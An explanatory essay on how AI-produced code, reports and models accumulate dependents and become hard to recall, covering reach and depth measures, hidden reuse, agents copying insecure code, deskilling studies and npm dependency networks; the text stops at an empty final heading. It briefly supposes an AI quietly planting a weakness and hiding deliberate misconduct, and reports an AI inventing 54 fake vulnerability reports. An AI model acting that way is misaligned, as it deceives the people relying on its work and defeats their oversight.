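# How delegated AI work becomes load-bearing and hard to recall

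## What it means to depend on AI work and to recall it

Delegated AI work is work that a person or organisation hands to an AI system. Much of it produces something that lasts, such as a program, report, dataset, trained model or recorded decision. Other people, and increasingly other AI systems, then build on it. If someone later finds a fault in the original, or a reason to distrust the system that made it, deleting the original may not be enough, because whatever others built on it also needs checking and some of it needs repair. Much of the evidence about such problems comes from software and records that people made, and it applies to AI work only by analogy.

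One case involving AI work came to light in the summer of 2026. Within days, someone posted 55 reports of software vulnerabilities to a project on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. According to *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026), the security company JFrog found that an AI had invented the flaws described in 54 of them. By then the reports had reached the US government's official vulnerability database, and one entry from the batch had scored 10, the highest severity rating. Companies run scanning tools that use such databases to decide which software to flag. Constantin particularly worries that coding agents, AI systems that write and change code on their own, may treat the entries as real.

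### The terms

An artifact is any lasting product of delegated work, such as one of the invented flaw reports. A dependent is anything that would fail, change or need rechecking if the artifact went away. The real database entry is a direct dependent because it uses the report itself. If a company's scanner raised an alert because of the entry, a coding agent might then rewrite part of the company's login code to resolve the alert. The alert and the rewritten code would be transitive dependents because they would depend on the report through the entry.

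Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of dependents resting on an artifact. Here it is three, counting the entry, the alert and the code change. Reach is the total number of dependents, direct and transitive, which here is also three. If 200 companies' scanners raise the alert and 50 of those companies change their code, reach rises to 251 while depth stays at three. Both are harder to measure in a real system, partly because of undeclared dependents, which no record lists. If the agent left no note of the alert that prompted its rewrite, the company will find the connection only by searching or when something breaks.

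An artifact is load-bearing when nobody can remove it without repairing or losing other things that matter. If someone deletes an AI-written function that computes sales tax for a billing system, for example, the invoices stop. Dependence on a document is harder to notice. Deleting a report of a nonexistent flaw crashes nothing, and the login code written in response keeps running, possibly worse than before. The report is load-bearing only because somebody now has to review that code, and nothing in the running system will show that the review is needed.

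Recall means finding an artifact and its dependents after release, then removing, replacing or rechecking them. JFrog started a recall when it exposed the reports. Finishing it would mean finding every change people made because of the reports.

### Four acts that people confuse

Faulty AI work is easiest to undo immediately, before other work depends on it. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and its operator restores it from a backup a minute later, nothing has used the altered state, so the operator only has to reverse the deletion. Restoring the folder a month later may also require changing other work that now depends on the folder being gone.

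Fixing a fault in place means correcting the artifact and keeping it. OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a fault in a library for OAuth, a protocol that gives one application limited access to a user's account on another. An attacker could make the library skip PKCE, a check that the application redeeming a login code is the one that requested it. The natural remedy is a corrected version, which applications can adopt without a redesign. Fixing in place is usually right when the fault is known and small. It works less well when people distrust the maker, because then nobody knows which lines to fix.

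A fix also has to reach the versions people run. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses what Nisimi calls backport gaps, in which a security fix exists on a project's main branch, where development happens, but is missing from a released version. People running that release still have the fault even though the developers have fixed it. Neither example depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

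Withdrawing the AI model is different from recalling its work. When a developer retires the model or a customer cuts off its access, the model produces nothing new, but its existing work stays in place. For example, code the model wrote remains in a company's products after the company shuts the model off.

The last of the four is recalling the work the model already did. It is the only one whose difficulty depends mainly on what everyone else has done since, and a plan for shutting a model off does not cover it.

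### How much work AI now produces

No single number measures dependence on AI work. Companies count different things, and most of those that publish figures also sell AI tools, so the definitions are worth reading closely.

The broadest count comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual report on activity on its platform. It counts pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project that a reviewer can accept or reject. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million in one month, about six times March's volume. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher. However, a pull request may be one line or ten thousand, and it may never be accepted.

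A smaller number may matter more for dependence because it comes from critical open-source software, which much other software relies on. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories of this software. The share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose there from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, and the share that maintainers rejected fell. The number may be smaller because these maintainers are more cautious than the average GitHub user. It may also be smaller because it comes from an earlier month and a narrower test of what counts as agent work. *Agentic Much?* (2026) instead estimates how many projects use agents at all. Based on the traces agents leave behind, it puts the share between 15.85% and 22.60% of 129,134 projects, which it describes as very high for a technology only months old.

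Inside the AI companies the shares are much larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80% as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this ratio almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. By October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the company's stock-market filing, put the figure for Claude's share at 90%. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026) reports that some engineers at both companies had stopped writing code themselves by January.

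Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* also cites a survey by the code-checking company Sonar, in which 1,149 respondents estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. No one has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

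Outside code, the figures are vaguer. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Alphabet counted nearly 32 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, through the interfaces that let other companies' software use its models. That rate was up 40% in three months. The count measures traffic, much of which must be questions, abandoned drafts and text that somebody read once. How much of it anyone kept and built on is unknown.

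### The argument that this is a risk

The case for worrying about all this has four premises:

1. People often discover faults in AI work, or misaligned conduct by the AI that did it, long after the work went into use. (Misaligned conduct is pursuing something other than what the system's users wanted, for instance by quietly planting a weakness.)
2. Dependents gather in the meantime.
3. Removing the work can then cost its holder more than the harm the holder bears.
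4. So known bad work stays in place.

The last of these is partly a conclusion, because it follows from the cost premise if we assume that holders act on their own costs and not on everyone's. That assumption is plausible for most companies.

The claim that discovery comes late is about detection delay, the time between an artifact's first use and the discovery of a reason to recall it. Testing the claim would require the dates of both events for a large sample of AI artifacts, along with records of the faults that reviewers caught before release. A collection of famous late discoveries would not be enough, because it leaves out the early ones.

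The evidence so far is indirect and mostly about human work. Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on old changes and concluded that the tool would have detected about one in three of the bugs that had caused earlier claude.ai incidents. People wrote that code, and all of those bugs had passed the checks used at the time. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for securing important software, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Flaws can therefore go unnoticed in heavily used systems for a long time, but the same result suggests that they may be found sooner once AI searches for them. Neither finding is much evidence about deliberate misconduct, which a capable model might try to hide.

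To test whether AI work gains dependents over time, researchers would have to follow the same artifacts for months, regularly count what depends on them, and do the same for comparable human work. If people throw away nearly all AI output within a week, the premise holds for only a small set of artifacts, and it would make sense to identify that set. Rojas reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests on GitHub change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. This hints that agents' changes spread at least as widely through a project as people's do, but the evidence is weak because the number of files a change touches doesn't measure how much other work depends on it.

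The premise about cost depends heavily on the word "holder". Suppose a payroll company discovers that an AI-written module is leaking customer data. Replacing the module would cost $2 million, while the leak will cost the company $300,000 and its customers $4 million. If the company counts only its own losses, it will keep the module, even though removing it would be better for everyone taken together. If the customers' loss were only $1 million, the total harm would be $1.3 million, less than the price of removal, and keeping the module would be better overall. So leaving a flawed artifact in place is not always a mistake. Evidence for the premise would have to come from real recalls, with the hours and money spent on them and some estimate of who bore the harm. Those hours should include the search, which is easy to forget. An Anthropic employee, describing days when everything breaks,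 wrote: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

In ordinary software, a backport gap occurs when a fix exists but a release still lacks it. By analogy, these gaps are ambiguous evidence that people knowingly leave bad AI work in place, because an oversight would produce the same gap as a decision that the fix wasn't worth shipping. A better test would start with artifacts whose holders know about the fault, count how many are still in use six months later, and ask the holders why. Better warnings would help a lot if most bad work belongs to people who never heard of the problem, but they won't help with holders who have already decided that a fix isn't worth it.

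### Two opposed views of how hard it will be to turn back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental AI development could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, to the point of an existential catastrophe. In this scenario, ordinary incentives are enough to cause the erosion, without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile AI. Whenever an AI does a job better or more cheaply than a person, an organisation has a reason to switch, and one that holds out falls behind its competitors. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people to run them, so people lose leverage over them as that need shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues want more research and data collection, international coordination and regulation before this goes far.

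*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a much wider argument than the one about recall. It is about who steers society, whereas recall concerns particular pieces of work, and a company could get badly stuck with old AI code even if people remained firmly in charge of society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, says they share the assumption that technical progress continues without interruption while humans lose ground. The argument about recall doesn't depend on that assumption, because last year's code can become too hard to remove even if no better model ever appears.

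Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish advances in AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and adoption, which moves at the pace of people and organisations. In his slides for a talk on this work, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion. In their view, people stay in control, and exercising that control becomes a growing part of their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. Work that turns out faulty after many others have built on it seems a fair example of a diffuse risk. On this view, institutions would handle it much as they handle other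 defective products, and they would have time to learn how. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the essay part by part, but invites pushback, especially on labour and on how much current models help.

Adoption has gone furthest in coding, where the evidence partly supports both sides. AI's share of pull requests rose from 17% to over 40% in six months, which is hard to reconcile with slow diffusion if drafting code counts as adoption. But drafting is only the first step. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but software output did not fully reflect the gains because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.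 It is also mildly reassuring, since reviewers under that load could have started approving changes without checking them properly.

But firms have a reason to remove bottlenecks such as human review. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge, and the company expects human review to slow AI development if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes. Giving AI more of the review might catch more faults early, but it would also remove some of the friction that, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, leaves time to correct mistakes. Finding faults faster also helps only if somebody can repair them. In its account of Glasswing, Anthropic says the bottleneck in cyber defence has already moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them fast enough.

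## How AI work gathers dependents

Until someone repairs a faulty artifact, more work can come to depend on it. This happens in five ways: people and AI agents use the artifact openly, use it without leaving a record, adjust other things to its faults, copy its patterns, or lose the ability to do the job without it. All five also happen with human work. The evidence on unrecorded use and adjustment comes from systems that people built, while the studies of copying and lost skill involve AI directly.

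### Declared reuse

Dependents are easiest to find when the dependence is written down. Programs name the libraries they import, reports cite other reports, and web pages link to datasets. If a billing system imports an AI-written tax function, a text search will find the import line.

Such records usually cover only one step, however. The billing team knows about the tax function, but it may not know that the finance department's forecast cites its invoice totals. Finding the forecast means following references from one artifact to the next, and the search stops at any missing reference. A citation also doesn't show whether a report took a minor figure or its main conclusion from the source.

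Coding agents call existing functions less often than they could. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 75 tasks, each adding functions to an existing Python library over five turns. A new agent session handled each turn, starting from the code that earlier sessions had left. Even the best combination of model and agent software failed to call 24.3% of the library functions that a reference solution used. It also failed to call 13.6% of the relevant functions from earlier turns, although the instructions listed them. The agents had read nearly all of that earlier code, so they weren't simply failing to find it.

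By the fifth turn, 50.8% of the tasks contained at least one function that largely rewrote an existing one, up from 13.8% after the first turn. This measure can only rise, because a task stays counted once it has had one duplicate. The agents' code passed its tests at about the same rate throughout, so a team that looks only at test results wouldn't notice the duplicates. Because an AI model wrote the reference solutions, the benchmark doesn't show whether human programmers would have duplicated less.

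A program with its own copy of the tax rule keeps running when someone removes the original function. But if the rule was wrong, the copy is wrong too, and someone trying to recall the rule can't find the copy by tracing imports.

### Undeclared reuse

Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, says that once a software interface (the functions one program offers to others) has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. For example, an AI-written function might return a company's customers sorted by name, though its documentation doesn't promise any order. A colleague's mailing program imports the function and writes to the first 500 customers on Monday and the next 500 on Tuesday, which works only if the order stays the same. If a new version released between the two mailings returned the same customers in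 a different order, it would still match the documentation, but some customers could get two letters and others none. A list of the programs that import the function would include the mailing program but wouldn't show that it relies on the order.

Wright drew the law from years of changing shared code at Google, where even simple changes caused failures in distant systems. It is a rule of thumb, and we can infer little from it about an artifact with three users. Feathers points out in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that users can force maintainers to preserve behaviour they never meant to support, and that this also happens outside software. A weekly report written by AI could gain such a user if somebody's spreadsheet pulls data from the third column of its table.

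Sometimes even the use goes unrecorded. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), an early account of this problem in machine learning based on the authors' experience at Google, calls such users "undeclared consumers". For example, one team might train a model to predict which customers will cancel, and write its predictions to a log. Another team finds the log and feeds it into a system that decides who gets a discount. When the first team changes its model, the discounts change too, and neither team knows why.

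Engineers with a deadline will use the most convenient data, so Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions or formal service agreements. They also explain that data dependencies are harder to trace than code dependencies, because standard programming tools can list which code depends on which, but comparable tools for data were far less common. In one of their examples, a company adopts new product numbers and leaves the old ones in its database. A model keeps using the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the model loses an input it still used.

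The paper describes patterns without counting them, so it doesn't show how common undeclared consumers are. AI agents could plausibly make them more common. An agent that searches a company's shared folders for background may build on another agent's summary without anyone deciding that it should.

### Adaptation to faults

People often work around a fault instead of getting it fixed. Suppose an AI-written model overestimates delivery times by two days. The web team notices and subtracts two days before showing customers a date, so the dates are right. If someone later corrects the model but leaves the subtraction in place, the shop will promise parcels two days before they can arrive.

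Sculley and colleagues describe a version of this in which a second model learns the adjustment. Suppose model *m* solves one problem and a team needs to solve a slightly different one. The quick way is to train a small correction *c* on top of the existing model. In the simplest case the new model is

*m′(x) = m(x) + c(x)*

where training chooses *c(x)* to make up the difference between *m(x)* and the right answer to the new problem. That difference includes any errors *m* makes. If someone later improves *m* and its output changes by some amount, the output of *m′* changes by the same amount, and answers that were right become wrong. Another team may meanwhile have trained a further correction on top of *m′*. Sculley and colleagues call such a stack a "correction cascade". It can end in what they call an improvement deadlock, where making any one model more accurate makes the whole system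 worse. They suggest teaching the original model to handle both problems, or accepting the cost of a separate model for the new one.

A model that takes in a badly calibrated signal will probably learn to compensate for it, even if nobody intends this, and fixing the signal without notice then disrupts the model. The code that moves data into and out of a general-purpose package also tends to tie a system to that package's quirks. Sculley and colleagues suggest that such "glue code" could make up 95% or more of a mature machine-learning system.

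Adaptation is hard to see because nothing is visibly broken. Subtracting two days looks like an ordinary business rule, and any test of the final date will pass. The problem appears only when someone tries to fix the delivery model. A coding agent could add this kind of workaround in minutes, especially if it has permission to edit the web shop but not the delivery model. This is a guess based on how agents work, because the evidence from Google is about systems that people built.

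### Imitation

Programmers have always learned from the code around them and copied answers from websites without fully understanding them. Coding agents similarly read parts of an existing project before writing anything, so they can match its style. If the code they read has a security flaw, they may reproduce it elsewhere.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in two ways in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. In 96 tasks, an agent had to write a new web application in a project that already held unrelated applications. The researchers ran the tasks with secure existing applications, with insecure ones, and with none. Compared with having none, insecure existing applications reduced the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4% on average.

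The second test was closer to ordinary maintenance and used 20 pairs of tasks from five widely used C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw, such as a missing check that data fits in the space set aside for it, and asked an agent to rewrite it. The tasks in each pair differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. The share of secure answers was 35.4% lower on average when the similar code was insecure. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.4%, because the second test compared bad examples with good ones and the researchers chose places where a flaw had already occurred.

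All the agents tested wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. They included agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were tested only on the C and C++ tasks. Warning the agents to be careful reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and telling them to follow the existing style made it stronger. Flaws that couldn't arise in the new task made little difference, which suggests the agents were copying particular patterns and not just lowering their general standard. Secure surrounding code made the new code more secure, so copying can spread good work too.

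Lack of knowledge doesn't explain much of this. Agents asked to review their own flawed code identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code, they attributed the flawed choice to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own choices may be wrong, so the controlled comparison is better evidence of copying than these explanations.

Sun and colleagues describe their study as the first of its kind on coding agents. Earlier work had found that insecure examples affect simpler tools that complete code as a programmer types. The new study measures a single round of copying, and humans probably wrote much of the code the agents copied from. It doesn't show how far a flaw in AI-written code would spread over a year as agents read each other's work. That would also depend on how long such code stays in a project.

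Copies are unusual dependents because they keep running after the original is deleted. They don't matter if the company is deleting the original only because it no longer needs the feature, but every copy needs checking if the reason is a security flaw. The number of dependents a recall has to deal with can therefore vary widely with the reason for it.

### Loss of the alternative

An organisation can also come to depend on AI work because nobody there can do the job any more. The people who once did it forget how or leave, and new staff never learn. Imports and logs don't show this kind of dependence, and staff may not notice it until they have to take the work back.

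The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls part of this problem "cognitive debt", extending the term "technical debt", which means the future work that a shortcut in the code creates. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. In one of Storey's courses, a student team building a product came to a standstill in week eight because simple changes kept breaking unexpected things. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should fit together. They also hadn't written down their reasons, a gap Storey calls "intent debt".

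*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of software engineers' discussions, defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand for its current or future work. By this definition, a team can safely ignore how an AI-written module works for years, as long as the team never has to change it. Recalling the module would suddenly increase how much the team needs to understand.

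Some engineers reply that this is just poor discipline, and that clear specifications, careful reviews and good documentation would prevent it. Storey agrees in principle, but argues that AI produces code so quickly that even disciplined teams must deliberately slow down to keep up with it. The evidence for cognitive debt in teams is still mostly anecdotes like the one about the students. Controlled studies have looked at individual skill instead.

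The most relevant study for software is Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A random half could use an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. (The paper also puts the gap at 17%, but the difference it reports, 4.15 points out of 27, is about 15%.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the other 26 did not.

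The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people would need to take work back from AI. Programmers without AI had typically run into three errors, compared with one for those using it, and had to work out how to fix them. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four who handed it all the coding averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions.

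Shen and Tamkin measured whether people gained a new skill in about an hour, so their study doesn't show whether experts lose existing skills over several years. They expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because agents leave people with less to do, but they didn't test that.

Short experiments outside programming suggest the same thing. In a reading task with 168 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that those who had used AI solved 76% of the problems after losing access to it, compared with 89% for those who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone, though they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. Such results are hard to extend to whole professions because, as *Toward Measuring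 AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains, experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while large-scale data on everyday AI use doesn't show what anyone learned.

For experienced professionals, the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after in which it was switched off. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

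This was not a randomised comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. Adjusting for patients' age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but couldn't account for every difference between the groups. The later examinations that used AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of cases, which was below the earlier rate without AI, although the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload could explain that lower rate as well as a loss of skill could. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

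A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before the period with AI and 30.0% after it. This is a rougher measure than the Polish one because it doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the growth is. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

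The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients and may have become less attentive on the days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian design is more relevant to recall because it measures how people perform after the AI has gone, and the result is fairly reassuring. But these doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves while the AI only pointed things out on the screen. A company that has delegated a whole job to an agent for three years may have nobody who has practised it in that time, and neither study shows how quickly such people could recover their skill.

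### What AI changes

AI changes declared reuse least, because an import works the same way whoever wrote the code. It affects the other routes mainly through volume, speed and the lack of an author to ask.

Producing more artifacts creates more hidden dependents, even if each AI artifact is no more likely than a human one to gain one. If one in a hundred does, a company that produces ten times as many artifacts will have ten times as many hidden dependents. Agents also add to the number of users, and under Hyrum's law, the more users a system has, the more of its behaviors someone will depend on.

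Speed matters most for imitation and lost understanding. A flaw can spread through a project faster when agents write new code all day than when a few people do. Storey notes that teams have always worked with gaps in their understanding, but that those gaps can now grow much faster. People have to form some idea of how code works to write even a messy version by hand, but they may accept an agent's code without doing so.

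Human authors also forget and change jobs, so the missing author is a difference of degree. But while human authors are around, colleagues can ask them why they did something strange. An agent's session usually ends with the task. The company can ask the same model about the code later, but without notes from the original session, the model has to infer the reasons from the code, as a new employee would. Storey argues that teams should record their reasons when they make a decision, because recovering them later is difficult and sometimes impossible. Agents could help, since those in the experiments by Sun and colleagues could often name the code they had followed. A team that asked at the time and saved the answers would know where to start looking for copies.

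## Measuring how much rests on a piece of work

Before a company removes an AI-written function, it needs to know how many other things that will affect. Software engineers work this out by treating a system as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a piece of work, and each arrow runs from that piece to something it depends on. Reports and decisions can be graphed the same way if someone knows what they depend on. Nearly all the measurements so far come from software that people wrote, but the calculations are the same for work done by AI.

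### Following the links backwards

Suppose an AI-written function (A) rounds a company's dollar amounts to the nearest cent. The billing system (B) and the tax reports (C) both use it. Invoices (D) and refunds (E) depend on the billing system, and the annual filing (F) depends on the tax reports. Staff use the invoices to decide which customers to chase for late payment (G).

We can find what rests on A by following the arrows backwards. B and C use A directly. D, E and F use those, and G uses D. The search skips anything it has already listed and stops when nothing new turns up. A therefore has 2 direct dependents and a reach of 6.

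Depth needs a slightly different calculation because it is the length of the longest chain, and a search that skips parts it has already visited may find only the shortest. A part that nothing uses has a depth of 0. The depth of any other part is one more than the largest depth among its direct dependents. D has a depth of 1 because G uses it, which gives B a depth of 2 and A a depth of 3.

| Part | Direct dependents | Reach | Depth |
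|---|---|---|---|
| A, rounding function | B, C | 6 | 3 |
| B, billing | D, E | 3 | 2 |
| C, tax reports | F | 1 | 1 |
| D, invoices | G | 1 | 1 |
| E, refunds | none | 0 | 0 |
| F, annual filing | none | 0 | 0 |
| G, late-payment decisions | none | 0 | 0 |

Propagation cost describes the whole system instead of one artifact. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin introduced it in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006). It is the share of all ordered pairs of parts in which one part depends on the other, directly or indirectly. Each part also counts as depending on itself, since changing a part always affects that part. For a system of *N* parts,

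*propagation cost = (N + the sum of every part's reach) / N²*

The reaches in the table add up to 11, so the cost is (7 + 11)/49 = 18/49, or about 37%. This means a change to a randomly chosen part could affect about 37% of the system on average. A change to the rounding function could affect everything, while a change to the refunds affects only the refunds.

*Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2013) does the same thing for large systems with a matrix that has a row and a column for each part. A cell contains a 1 if the row's part directly uses the column's part. Multiplying the matrix by itself shows which parts are connected by two steps, multiplying again shows three, and combining the results shows every pair connected by a chain of any length. The number of filled cells in A's column is then A's reach plus one, because the count includes A itself.

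Coding agents can already run this kind of search inside a single program. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes tools that list the functions that call a given function, the code a change to it would affect, and the test files that cover a given source file.

### Why the same reach can mean different amounts of work

Two pieces of work can have the same reach but different depths. If all six dependents used A directly and nothing used them, A's reach would still be 6, but its depth would be 1. One search step would find all six, and six teams could start repairs at the same time. If the six formed a single chain, reach would again be 6, but depth would also be 6, and each repair might have to wait for the one before it. Propagation cost would be 27% in the first case and 57% in the second.

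Propagation cost also depends on where someone draws the boundary of the system. Suppose the company includes in the system 43 other programs that have nothing to do with A or with each other. Propagation cost then drops from 37% to 2.4%, although removing A would cause as much trouble as before. The measure is therefore useful for comparing two designs of the same product but a poor guide to whether a particular artifact is safe to remove.

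None of these numbers measures how many routes connect a dependent to the artifact. Suppose the annual filing takes some of its figures from the invoices as well as from the tax reports. If the company switches the tax reports to a new rounding function, the filing still depends on A through billing and invoices. The extra route makes the filing harder to separate from A but doesn't change A's reach or depth.

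Less rests on a piece of work when a substitute is readily available. Abate, Boender and colleagues (2009), in *Strong Dependencies between Software Components*, studied substitutes in Debian, a large collection of free software whose packages can declare that they need "b or c". Removing b breaks nothing if c is available, so Abate and colleagues count a dependence as "strong" only if nobody can install the first package without the second. They found that a declared substitute may be unusable. For example, a package may accept either q or r but be unable to run alongside r, so it needs q.

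In the Debian release studied most closely, which had 22,311 packages, only one package listed *ncurses-bin* as a direct dependency, but 7,721 packages, its "strong dependents", could not be installed without it. *gcc-4.3-base* had 43 direct dependents and 20,128 strong ones. Ranking packages by direct dependents gave nearly the same order as ranking them by strong dependents (rank correlation 0.93), so a count of direct dependents is a fair guide to the importance of most packages, but it can badly underrate a few of the most important ones.

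Strong dependence gives only a minimum for how much rests on b, because a computer that uses b may still have problems when b changes, even if it could have used c instead. A substitute also can't undo past errors. If the rounding function has been wrong for a year, replacing it with a standard one fixes future invoices, but somebody still has to check the old ones.

### Loops inside programs

Real systems often contain loops, unlike the rounding example. Suppose the billing system starts checking the late-payment decisions before it bills a customer. Billing then depends on those decisions, which depend on the invoices, which depend on billing. A change to any of the three can pass through the other two and affect it again. Propagation cost rises from 37% to 47%, and the longest chain no longer has an end, so anyone measuring depth has to treat the loop as a single part.

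Baldwin and colleagues found a group of this kind in an early version of the Mozilla browser software, with 561 files that made up a third of the program. Each of them depended directly or indirectly on all the others, and another 448 files depended on the group. A change to any one of the 561 could therefore affect 1,008 other files, or about 60% of the program. These counts, together with the 225 files that the group relied on, imply a propagation cost of at least about 28%.

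Direct links were a poor indicator of this. Mozilla and a large commercial program had similar scores on a standard measure of how closely the parts of a program connect (5.39 and 4.86), but the largest loop in the commercial program held only 3.5% of its files. Across 1,286 releases of 17 programs, Baldwin and colleagues found one dominant group of mutually dependent files in 70% to 80% of the releases. They didn't choose the programs at random, so the share may differ for software in general.

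Developers can deliberately reduce this kind of dependence. The 2006 study found that the first version of Mozilla was less modular than the operating system Linux, so its parts depended more on one another. Mozilla's developers later redesigned it to be more modular, and it then surpassed Linux. They were working within one program, so they could change both a piece of code and the code that depended on it. A company whose AI-written library is used elsewhere usually can't change the code that depends on it.

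Even in a well-organised program, changing one part can affect many others. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (2013) estimated that changing a random file in Firefox could directly affect 10 files and indirectly affect more than 2,300.

### Networks of shared packages

Reach grows much larger when programs share code through a public registry. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study. It covers npm, the main registry for JavaScript, up to April 2018, when npm had 676,539 packages. Its figures are now out of date, since *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (Mens and Decan, 2024) puts the total at about 4.9 million by October 2024.

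Between 2011 and 2018, the average number of packages that an npm package used directly rose only from 1.3 to 2.8. But each of those packages used others, and by 2018 installing an average package meant trusting about 80 more, published by about 40 maintainers. In the other direction, an average package reached about 230 others, while each of the top five reached between 134,774 and 166,086. (Over the same set of packages, the averages of 80 and 230 would have to be equal, because every dependence has two ends. Zimmermann and colleagues presumably counted the two differently, so both are best read as rough.)

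The maintainers were a smaller group with even more influence. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 together could reach more than half the registry. Distrusting a maintainer is the closest historical parallel to distrusting an AI model, because the recall has to start from every package that person published. Those packages share many dependents, so adding up the totals for each package would count the shared ones more than once. Zimmermann and colleagues count each dependent once, and someone recalling everything a particular model wrote would need to do the same.

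The measured reach of a piece of work can depend heavily on which links are counted. In 2018, an attacker released a malicious version of *eslint-scope*, part of a tool that programmers use to check their code. Zimmermann and colleagues normally leave such tools out of their counts, because npm doesn't install them along with the finished package. When they included them for this case, they found that *eslint-scope* reached more than 100,000 packages.

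Dependence in these registries is very uneven. Mens and Decan describe an earlier comparison of seven registries in which fewer than 17% of the packages with any dependents had more than 80% of the dependents. If AI-written artifacts follow the same pattern, a company will learn little from their average number of dependents and should look for the few artifacts with a great many. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI work.

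### How far known flaws spread

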